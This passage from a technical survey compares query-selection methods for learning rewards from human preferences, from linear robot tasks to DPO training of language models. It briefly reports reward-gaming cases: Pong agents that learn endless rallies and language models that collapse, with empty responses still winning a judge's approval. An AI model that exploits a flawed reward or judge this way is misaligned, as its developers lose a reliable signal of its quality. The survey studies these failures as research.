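Information gain learns the weights better than maximum regret in the first task and about equally well in the other two. Maximum regret produces equally good behaviour in the first task and better behaviour in the others. In the mobile robot task, maximum regret found the right path while its estimate of the weights was still poor, much as the car in the three-drive example could serve a passenger it hadn't identified.

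Maximum regret does not seem to have gained an unfair advantage from the paths it showed. It always shows paths that are optimal for someone, whereas information gain chose from 500,000 pairs of random drives in the driving tasks. However, Wilde and colleagues report that giving information gain optimal drives made no difference in those tasks, and both methods chose from the same paths in the mobile robot task. Maximum regret's queries were also easier to answer. In the four-feature driving task, the simulated users picked the better option with an average probability of 0.94 under maximum regret and 0.84 under information gain. The study had no random baseline and no human participants.

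The learner's main practical difficulty is finding the best behaviour for every sampled weighting (200 in the driving tasks). This is easy for shortest paths but takes a lot of computation when each weighting requires training a new controller.

Information gain about the weights is still a common choice. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses it for robot trajectories, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies it to the parameters of learned reward models. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines information gain with maximum regret. Its learner generates the best trajectory for each of several different sampled weightings, as maximum regret does, but then picks the pair with the highest information gain about the weights.

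### Decisions that are good enough

A robot rarely needs the exact best path, since a person may find several acceptable. Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, define a decision region as the set of hypotheses under which a given decision would succeed. In reward learning, a decision could be a drive, and its region could contain every weighting under which the drive scores within 5% of the best. Such regions can overlap. The learner stops when one region contains all the remaining hypotheses.

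EC², the edge-cutting method from the section on noisy answers, can't handle overlapping regions directly. Suppose there are three hypotheses and three drives, one that suits hypotheses 1 and 2, one that suits 2 and 3, and one that suits 1 and 3. Every pair of hypotheses has a drive that suits both, so EC² has no edges to cut, even though no drive suits all three. Javdani and colleagues therefore use hyperedges, which can join more than two hypotheses. Here, one hyperedge joins all three hypotheses, and ruling out any of them cuts it. Greedy selection chooses the query expected to cut the most hyperedge weight.

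They prove that the weight cut is adaptive submodular, which gives

expected cost of greedy ≤ (k ln(1/p_min) + 1) × expected cost of the best policy.

Here k is the number of places in each hyperedge and p_min is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. The proof relies on the same faulty cost theorem as the EC² proof, and the same repair quadruples the factor.

This guarantee is closer to what the person wants than a bound on removed probability, because reaching the target means having a decision that works. But the factor can be large. In one experiment, a robot arm had to find and push a button by touch, with 2,000 possible positions, k = 7 and 150 available tests. If the positions are equally likely, the original factor is 54 and the repaired one is 217. The repaired factor exceeds the number of available tests, so it guarantees nothing here, although two or three tests were usually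 enough.

The experiments compared hyperedge cutting with generalised binary search, EC² and greedy value of information. In a film-recommendation task, a simulated user chose between pairs of films until the learner could identify a suitable category. With eight overlapping categories, hyperedge cutting needed 6.7 queries on average and value of information needed 10.3. EC² needed 8 and binary search 8.5, even when they could stop as soon as one category was certain to suit the user. In the button task, value of information did about as well as hyperedge cutting, probably because the task needed so few tests. Neither experiment had a random baseline.

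The method assumes noise-free answers, and its computation grows exponentially with k. *Adaptive Submodular Ranking and Routing* (2016) later gave a polynomial-time algorithm with a better bound for the same problem. Noise remains an obstacle, as it is for EC², because noisy answers can't cut edges (*Efficient Online Learning for Optimizing Value of Information*, 2017).

### Agreement about what matters

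Ellis and colleagues let the designer decide what counts as a relevant difference. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that measures how well two reward functions agree, for example on how they rank a set of trajectories. The learner then picks the query after which two hypotheses drawn from the posterior should agree most. It scores each query by

Σ over answers a of E[ P(a | w) × P(a | w′) × f(w, w′) ] / E[ P(a | w) ],

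where w and w′ are independent draws from the current posterior. One set of posterior samples is enough to score every candidate query.

For example, let f be 0 if two passengers have the same best drive and −1 if they don't. On the road with drives E, F and G, the two passengers already agree on the best drive, so no query is worth asking. If the hurried and careful passengers are equally likely and want different drives, two passengers drawn at random disagree with probability 0.5. A query comparing two identical drives leaves that probability unchanged, but one comparing C and D lowers it to 0.39.

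Like the common objectives that Ellis and colleagues mention, this simple measure lacks the adaptive submodularity that their conditional guarantee requires. In the earlier case, the learner is 90% sure that the passenger is hurried, and answers are 95% reliable. A query that separates the two passengers lowers the expected disagreement by 0.11. If the answer is unexpected, repeating the query lowers it by 0.34, so the gain has risen. The gain also rises under any measure that scores identical reward functions as zero and different ones as negative, because with two hypotheses such a measure only multiplies these figures by a constant.

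Two of the three measures in the experiments are of this kind. EPIC distance ignores differences between reward functions that can't change the best policy, and ρ-projection compares how likely a noisily rational person would be to choose each trajectory in a set. The third, log-likelihood, measures how well each reward function predicts the choices that the other implies.

In all three experiments, the learner asked questions in one setting and had to use the reward in another:

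- In a synthetic task with 15 features, ten of the features had a different distribution in the new setting.
- In a simulated feeding task, the learner asked about one model of robot arm in order to find where a different model should hold the spoon.
- In a writing task, it compared Reddit comments about pets to learn a reward for comments about philosophy.

Every variant of the method that Ellis and colleagues tested beat information gain on every measure they reported, by up to 85%. The variant designed for a measure usually did best on it, but in the writing task the log-likelihood variant also did best on the ρ-projection measure. They suggest that greedy selection may be the reason.

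These tests favour the method because it uses the designer's knowledge of the new setting, which information gain cannot use. They show that specifying where the reward will be used helps, but not how much the method would help if the setting stayed the same. The answers were simulated, information gain was the only outside baseline, and the measures compared reward functions without checking how a robot would behave using them.

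A guarantee about behaviour itself is possible in a related problem. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) ask an expert for demonstrations from chosen starting points. Their learner maximises information about whether its current policy makes a costly mistake in each state. Once it is clear which of two actions is better, finding out by how much doesn't help with this objective. The paper bounds the expected number of demonstrations needed for the policy to be, with high posterior probability, within a chosen margin of the best. The bound requires a finite number of states and a known noise level. It also doesn't limit how far the strategy for choosing starting points can be from the best possible one, as adaptive submodularity would.

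### How the measure changes the result

Many of the experiments in earlier sections measured success by alignment. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) show in *Do we use the Right Measure?* that this measure can be misleading. In one example, a robot drives to a goal, and the user gives equal weight to a short path and a smooth one. Two estimates of the weights have the same alignment with the true weights but lead to different losses.

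| Estimated weights | Alignment | Reward lost, first goal | Reward lost, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

Alignment doesn't show which estimate is better for either goal. Measuring the reward on the first goal shows which is better for that goal, but the other estimate is better for the second.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that the loss of reward can be arbitrarily large at any alignment below 1, however close, and that an estimate that does well in a training task can earn almost none of the available reward in a test task. The result about alignment requires features that can differ without limit, because otherwise the bound at the start of this section caps the loss.

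They also measured how common these problems are in three simulated tasks: driving to a goal, driving in traffic and serving drinks. They drew 100 random weightings and treated each in turn as the user's, with the others as estimates. The average correlation between alignment and reward was only 0.41 to 0.45, and for individual users and tasks it ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. No learner produced these estimates, so most were probably further from the truth than a real learner's would be after many queries, and the correlation might be different among good estimates.

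Reward in one situation was also a weak guide to reward in another for both driving tasks, with average correlations of 0.44 and 0.48, but a better one for serving drinks, at 0.80. In their 2020 paper, Wilde and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.92 for driving in traffic. But their test situations differed from the training one only in where the other car started, while Wilde and Alonso-Mora used a wider variety of randomly generated situations. Testing a learned reward in several situations is therefore safer than relying on alignment or a single drive.

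The choice of measure also affects how large an improvement looks. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), an earlier paper on the CRED method, reports that CRED reduced the error in the learned reward by 84% and 97% in two navigation tasks, compared with the best baseline. The accuracy of the resulting policies rose by only five and one percentage points.

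Researchers don't know a real person's true weights, so they can't calculate alignment or lost reward. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) notes that log-likelihood avoids this problem, because it needs only the person's answers to held-out questions, but that it is hard to interpret except as a way to compare methods. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, instead compare the person's ranking of behaviours with the reward function's ranking. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) prefers this measure to training a policy and testing it, partly because training is resource-intensive and partly because the measure covers all the trajectories instead of only the best ones. However, the top of the ranking matters most for a robot that will optimise the reward. A reward function could put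 a thousand ordinary drives in the right order but rank a dangerous drive above them all, and the robot would then choose the dangerous drive.

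## Tests against random selection in neural reward models

A linear reward works only if the designer lists the right features. Many systems avoid listing features by training a neural network to compute a reward directly from the behaviour, such as the frames of a video game or the words of a response. A hypothesis is then one setting of all the network's weights, and the choice model is usually still logistic.

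The guarantees for volume removal and information gain don't require a linear reward, so switching to a neural reward doesn't by itself invalidate them. But nobody can compute the posterior over the network's weights. A small network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 4,096 weights between those layers alone, and fitting a Gaussian to them takes a covariance matrix of nearly 17 million entries. For a language model with 417 million weights, the matrix would have about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ entries.

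### What replaces the posterior

The usual substitute is an ensemble of several networks that start from different random weights or train on different resamples of the answers. The learner treats these networks as posterior samples. Dropout needs less computation because it uses only one network. It switches off a random subset of the network's units for each prediction, so repeated predictions differ.

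*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) uses both substitutes and scores queries either by information gain or by disagreement, p(1 − p), where p is the share of networks that favour the first option. A noise-free answer removes 2p(1 − p) of the probability on average, which is twice the disagreement score, so choosing queries by disagreement is generalised binary search with a handful of networks in place of the posterior. With only three networks, every pair they disagree on splits them two to one and gets the same score.

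Another approach freezes everything except the network's last layer. The reward is then a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, which is a linear model with learned features. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies classical experimental design to this layer in reward models for language. It uses the Fisher information,

Σ p(1 − p) ψψᵀ,

where the sum runs over the queries, ψ is the difference in features and p is the predicted probability of one answer. D-optimal design chooses queries that maximise the determinant of this matrix, which shrinks the region of plausible weights. If the values of p stayed fixed, the logarithm of the determinant (with a term for the prior) would have diminishing returns, and greedy selection would get at least 63% of the gain from the best fixed set. But p changes with every new estimate, and the features change too if the rest of the network keeps training.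 A survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that design methods of this kind often rely on local approximations to the reward model.

Retraining causes a further problem for ensembles. Suppose five networks all predict that a person will prefer drive A to drive B, so the estimated gain from asking about this pair is zero. After the person answers another query, the networks retrain, and now three predict A and two predict B, which raises the estimated gain to 0.48. With noise-free answers and a fixed list of hypotheses, agreement never turns into disagreement. But retraining replaces the hypotheses, so the adaptive submodularity of the fixed list no longer applies.

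The pool of queries often changes as well. If the system draws candidates from an agent that is still learning, earlier answers affect which comparisons are available later, so the best policy for the same pool is no longer a fixed benchmark. Neural systems also tend to choose dozens of queries between updates. For batches of 64, the batch guarantee for volume removal would allow a 64-fold increase in queries.

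### Games and simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots using human comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. The agent practised on the current reward estimate while people compared clips of its behaviour and the reward networks trained on the comparisons collected so far. The system usually had three reward networks. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most.

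Christiano and colleagues tested this ensemble rule by replacing it with random selection and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. They used 700 simulated answers per robot task and 5,500 per game. The results were mixed, and on some tasks the ensemble rule did worse than random selection. Christiano and colleagues call the rule "a crude approximation" and say they would ideally choose queries by their value of information.

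The timing of people's feedback had a clearer effect than the choice of clips they saw. In another test, the system collected all its comparisons at the start of training, and the reward networks captured only part of the true reward because the agent soon behaved in ways that the early clips didn't cover. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

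The cost of labels also limits what better selection can save. Christiano and colleagues estimate that training one Atari agent cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. A selection rule that halved the number of labels would save $18 per agent, minus the cost of any extra computing.

Later tests in simulated control also gave mixed results. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), choosing queries by disagreement between networks helped on some robot-arm tasks, particularly opening a drawer, and made no difference on others. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that disagreement beat random selection on a running robot for every number of initial random queries tested, but by more with 50 than with 25 or 100. The paper attributes this to 25 answers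 being too few to train a useful ensemble and 100 being enough to learn a good reward without active selection.

*LEMUR* (2026) compares random selection with a rule that picks the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed. The rule gave a modest gain, but random selection achieved most of the available return. How much behaviour each query covered mattered more than which clips the system chose. Christiano and colleagues also found that longer clips were more informative per comparison but less informative per frame.

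### An ensemble whose members are too alike

Active learning is attractive for language because labels take a long time to collect. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, calculate that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, take more than four years of full-time work. They tested active selection on comparisons that people had already made between summaries of Reddit posts. The learner could reveal 4,096 of about 93,000 labels, choosing each from 16 random candidates.

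The ensemble consisted of copies of a language model with 417 million parameters, each given a new random last layer and trained on a different resample of the data. One active learner selected the pairs on which the copies disagreed most. Another used Thompson sampling, picking a copy at random and then the candidate to which it gave the highest reward. A third used no ensemble and chose the pairs whose answers were hardest to predict. None significantly outperformed random selection over five runs.

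The third learner shares volume removal's flaw of favouring questions on which people themselves are divided. Disagreement between copies is supposed to measure only the learner's own uncertainty. To test this, Gleave and Irving replaced the person with a model trained on the full data set, so that they knew the true probability of every answer. The correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. The copies often agreed on a wrong prediction, even though the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated.

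Gleave and Irving suspect that the copies were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Staying close to that model reduces the number of labels needed but also removes the diversity that the uncertainty estimate depends on. Training several language models from scratch might restore that diversity, but it would take far more compute. They also caution that testing on a fixed data set may understate the value of active learning, because a system that wrote new pairs of summaries might find more informative ones.

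### A closer approximation to the posterior

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, by Zhou and Bıyık, tests whether a better approximation makes active selection more reliable. The method first trains a small reward network on a few answers and records how its weights change. It then restricts further learning to the 200 directions that best describe those changes. A Gaussian distribution over the weights then needs a covariance matrix of only 40,000 entries. An extended Kalman filter updates this distribution after each answer, treating the weights as a hidden state and replacing the logistic model with a linear approximation around the current estimate.

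Zhou and Bıyık compared the Kalman filter with an ensemble, dropout and two other approximations on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 queries each and 12 repetitions. Active selection did at least as well as random selection under all five approximations only when the objective was information gain, not disagreement or the entropy of the answer. The Kalman filter fitted held-out answers at least as well as the other methods and ran about five times as fast as the ensemble.

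These results favour information gain, but they don't confirm its theorem, because none of the five methods has the exact posterior that the theorem assumes. The answers in the main tests also came from the logistic model that the learners used. With labels from a crowd of human annotators, none of the methods predicted answers well. Zhou and Bıyık attribute this to annotators wanting different things, which a bell curve can't represent because it has only one peak. Better reward estimates did not clearly improve agents' behaviour. Agents trained on rewards from the different active methods performed about equally well, and they did about as well as agents trained on the true reward or slightly worse.

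### Language models that learn directly from comparisons

Many developers now train language models on comparisons without a separate reward network. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), training raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to a fixed reference model. The implicit reward of a response is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. In the online version, the model being trained also writes the candidate responses.

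*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compares random selection with a two-step rule in online DPO. The rule first keeps the prompts for which the model's responses are least predictable. From these, it keeps the pairs of responses with the largest difference in implicit reward. The rule has no guarantee, and its second step favours pairs where the model already clearly predicts which response is better, which information gain would tend to avoid.

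The experiments covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction-following, with four models of up to 7 billion parameters. Reward models and versions of GPT-5 supplied the labels instead of people. A trained model succeeded if a judge preferred its responses to those of the model before DPO and it did not lose accuracy on standard benchmarks.

Active selection did not consistently improve win rate. It had the higher average in six of the twelve combinations of model and judge on harmlessness, and in three of nine on instruction-following. In both settings, random selection did better in every comparison judged by a GPT-5 model. With the largest model and the full GPT-5 as judge, for example, its win rate was 55%, compared with 49% for active selection. Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of querying and updating, compared with 9 for random selection, because it had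 to generate and score a large pool of candidates.

Its clearest benefit was preventing collapse, in which a model learns to score well with the judge but loses its general abilities. The table shows the average change in benchmark accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the affected combinations.

| Task | Judge | Model | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | −9.6 | +0.1 |
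| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| Instruction-following | Skywork | Gemma-2B | −9.6 | −9.4 |
| Instruction-following | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | −10.4 | −0.7 |
| Instruction-following | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Active selection protected Gemma-2B on harmlessness but not on instruction-following, and in the last row only the runs with active selection collapsed. Each figure averages three runs, with standard deviations of 14 to 19 points where the average fell sharply. One collapsed run out of three could produce such numbers, so they are weak evidence that either rule is safer.

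A high win rate also doesn't rule out collapse. In one run with Gemma-2B, all 16 sampled responses were eventually empty, yet the judge's win rate rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection is hard to beat because pretrained models need little steering and their own responses already form a varied pool. They tested only one active selection rule and leave open whether the result holds for much larger models.

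Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report far more positive results in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model with fewer than 20,000 labels and matched a conventional system that used 200,000. They project a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels. Their learner estimates its uncertainty with an ensemble of small networks on top of a language model, and uses that estimate to choose which two responses to compare. A larger reward model simulated the human labels.

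The tenfold saving doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing queries. The conventional system collected every label from the original model before any training, whereas the new learner updates after every 64 labels and includes a small change to the training signal that prevents it from deteriorating. The online learner in the same study is a better control because it has both features but picks two of 16 responses at random to compare. Continual updating probably accounts for part of the saving, just as late feedback helped the Pong agents.

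### Pairs with a large gap in quality

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares several selection rules on the same prompts and candidate responses. For each prompt, 30 language models each write a response. An ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model estimates how good each response is and how uncertain that estimate is. The rule under test selects two responses, a large language model judges which is better, and the ensemble retrains on all the labels so far. The researchers then use the finished data set to train a separate reward model and to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO.

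Three of the rules come from research on dueling bandits, the problem of repeatedly choosing two options to compare, usually to find the best one. InfoMax picks the pair whose comparison is most uncertain. Double Thompson sampling draws two sets of plausible rewards and takes the best response under each. MaxMinLCB picks a response that looks good even under pessimistic estimates and pairs it with its strongest competitor.

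Melikidze and colleagues add two rules of their own, both designed to select pairs of responses with a large gap in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs the best response under one set of plausible rewards with the worst under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair that would have the largest gap if the estimates were wrong in the direction that widens it most. The table gives the fine-tuned model's improvement over the untrained model on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over four benchmarks.

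| Selection rule | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a large Qwen model against a small one | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as significant. By these thresholds, all three dueling-bandit rules were worse than random selection for fine-tuning. For reward modelling, two were worse, and the third, InfoMax, was ahead by slightly less than the threshold. Both large-gap rules beat random selection in both columns. For fine-tuning, they did better with 5,000 to 10,000 labels than random selection did with 60,000.

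The dueling-bandit rules have guarantees, but for a different goal. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB have bounds on the total loss from choosing inferior options, and InfoMax has a bound on the number of comparisons needed to find the best one. In these experiments, the first two found good responses, as intended, but then tended to compare two good responses with each other, which gave the fine-tuned model little contrast to learn from. The large-gap rules have no guarantee for either column.

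The rule in the last row always prefers the response of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to that of one with 0.6 billion. It uses no judge and no estimate of uncertainty, yet it had the highest fine-tuning score, which suggests that most of the benefit for fine-tuning comes from the gap in quality between the two responses. The reward model trained on its data was much worse than the one from random selection, probably because every comparison involved the same two models. More than half of double reversed Thompson sampling's advantage over random selection came from a single benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model rates the responses.

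### Near-ties and a bound on labels

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for almost the opposite rule. Their learner must work out which response is better in every pair in a fixed pool. If the estimated reward difference for a pair is 2 ± 1.5, the sign is already settled and more labels for that pair are wasted. If it is 0.2 ± 0.6, the sign is still in doubt even though the estimate is more precise. Standard experimental design considers only the margin of error, so it would choose the first pair.

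They prove a bound for a linear reward with logistic answers, on the assumption that some setting of the weights describes the person exactly and that no pair is an exact tie. The main term is proportional to

ρ = min over λ of max over pairs of [ V_λ(ψ) / (w·ψ)² ].

λ is the share of labels that goes to each pair, V_λ(ψ) is the resulting variance of a pair's estimated reward difference (scaled to one label), and w·ψ is the true difference. For the same variance, a pair with a difference of 0.1 needs 100 times as many labels as one with a difference of 1. The bound is instance-dependent, meaning that it is lower for pools with clearer differences, whereas the earlier guarantees they compare it with cover only the worst case.

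Zhao and Jun also prove that no method with the same reliability can do much better than this term when the true differences are moderate. If no difference exceeds 3, ρ is at most about 2.8 times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound. If the limit is 5, ρ is at most about 19 times that quantity. These comparisons leave out logarithms, constants and the bound's other terms.

The other terms are very large. Zhao and Jun's synthetic test has 100 pairs, 15 features and reward differences of up to 1. For a 5% chance of failure, the theorem's algorithm would need about six million labels in its warm-up phase. After the main phase, it must also repeat all of that phase's queries, because its confidence bound requires data that it didn't choose in response to earlier answers. Zhao and Jun therefore tested a practical version with a warm-up of 75 labels and no repeated queries. It beat random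 selection and four other baselines at determining the signs of the reward differences, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

Their test on human preferences uses a simpler greedy rule, which picks the pair with the largest

D(ψ) − |ŵ·ψ|,

the margin of error minus the size of the estimated difference. This rule has a theoretical advantage in one constructed example, where each pair depends on its own separate weight and only one pair is close. With 15 pairs and a difference of 0.1 in the close one, standard design needs labels of order 15/0.1² = 1,500, and the greedy rule needs 15 + 1/0.1² = 115, ignoring constants and logarithms. For ordinary data, the rule is a heuristic.

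The human data came from Anthropic's collection of comparisons between helpful and harmless responses. The learner trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter model, in batches of 50 labels, and Zhao and Jun averaged the results over 50 runs. The reward model trained with the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained with random selection or the other baselines. It was also better at picking the best of eight new responses, as scored by two larger reward models, though some of the confidence intervals included zero.

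Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, also favour close pairs. They trained reward models and DPO models on the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap. On all four data sets, both kinds of model did better overall than with a random 10%. They argue that a smaller gap produces a larger update in DPO. But their method filters labelled data rather than choosing which labels to collect. The gap is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and the ranking puts negative gaps first, so a learner that hasn't seen the label can't tell whether the gap is positive or negative.

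### Why the lessons conflict

None of these experiments tests a neural method with a guarantee from adaptive submodularity. The table compares the main language-model studies and the control study by Zhou and Bıyık.

| Study | Source of labels | What is trained | Measure | What beat random selection | Guarantee for the tested method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Stored human comparisons | A whole language model as reward model | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Nothing | None |
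| Zhou and Bıyık | Mostly simulated, logistic | A small reward network | Fit to held-out answers | Information gain, for some approximations | Only with an exact posterior |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 | A language model, by online DPO | Win rate and benchmarks | Nothing consistently | None |
| Melikidze and colleagues | A language-model judge | A DPO model and a reward model | Benchmarks | Large gaps | None for large-gap rules |
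| Zhao and Jun, human data | Stored human comparisons | A linear layer on frozen features | Accuracy and best of eight | Pairs with a doubtful sign | Only in a constructed example |
| Qi and colleagues | Existing human and synthetic labels | A reward model and a DPO model | Benchmarks | Small or negative gaps | None |

Part of the conflict is about what counts as a near-tie. In the choice between drives C and D with the feature differences tripled, a learner that can't tell whether the passenger is hurried or careful estimates a reward difference of zero, but either passenger would pick their preferred drive 95% of the time. This pair is close for the learner but easy for the person, whereas two almost identical drives are close for both. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule would favour the first pair because its margin of error is much larger, and so would information gain. Early in learning, the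 "easy questions" of the robot experiments and the near-ties of Zhao and Jun can therefore be the same questions. Once the margins of error have shrunk, Zhao and Jun's rule moves on to pairs that the person also finds close. That makes sense if every pair counts equally, but mistakes on such pairs lose little reward.

Large gaps also help because, in DPO, a labelled pair is both evidence about preferences and an example of what to write and what to avoid. For example, asking about drives A and B doesn't help to tell the hurried passenger from the careful one, but a model trained on the answer still learns to produce A instead of B. A query can be useful for training behaviour even when it is worthless for identifying the reward, which is why a fixed rule with no uncertainty estimate could do so well in fine-tuning and so badly in reward modelling.

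This explanation is incomplete, because DeltaUCB also produced the best reward model. It may have benefited from clearer labels, since a judge's choice between two nearly equal responses is partly arbitrary. DeltaUCB also accounts for uncertainty when estimating the gap, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of large gaps. The rule in Oh and colleagues' study also favored large gaps, without success, but its candidates all came from one model and probably varied less than responses from 30 models.

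Qi and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues both fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO, using UltraFeedback, a large collection of prompts and responses, but reached opposite conclusions. This is probably because they selected from different pools. Qi and colleagues say that each pair in their version of UltraFeedback already consists of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt, so they were choosing the hardest cases from a set of large gaps. Melikidze and colleagues were choosing from all possible pairs of responses from 30 models. The studies also measure the gap differently. Qi and colleagues use the implicit reward of a model that has already learned from many preferences, while Melikidze and colleagues use an estimate that improves as labels arrive.

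The source of the labels limits all these comparisons. Simulated people and automated judges don't get tired or misread a question, and stored human labels cover only the pairs that someone chose to collect. None of the comparisons with random selection in the table had people answer queries as the learner selected them, so they can't show whether people can reliably answer the questions a neural learner selects.
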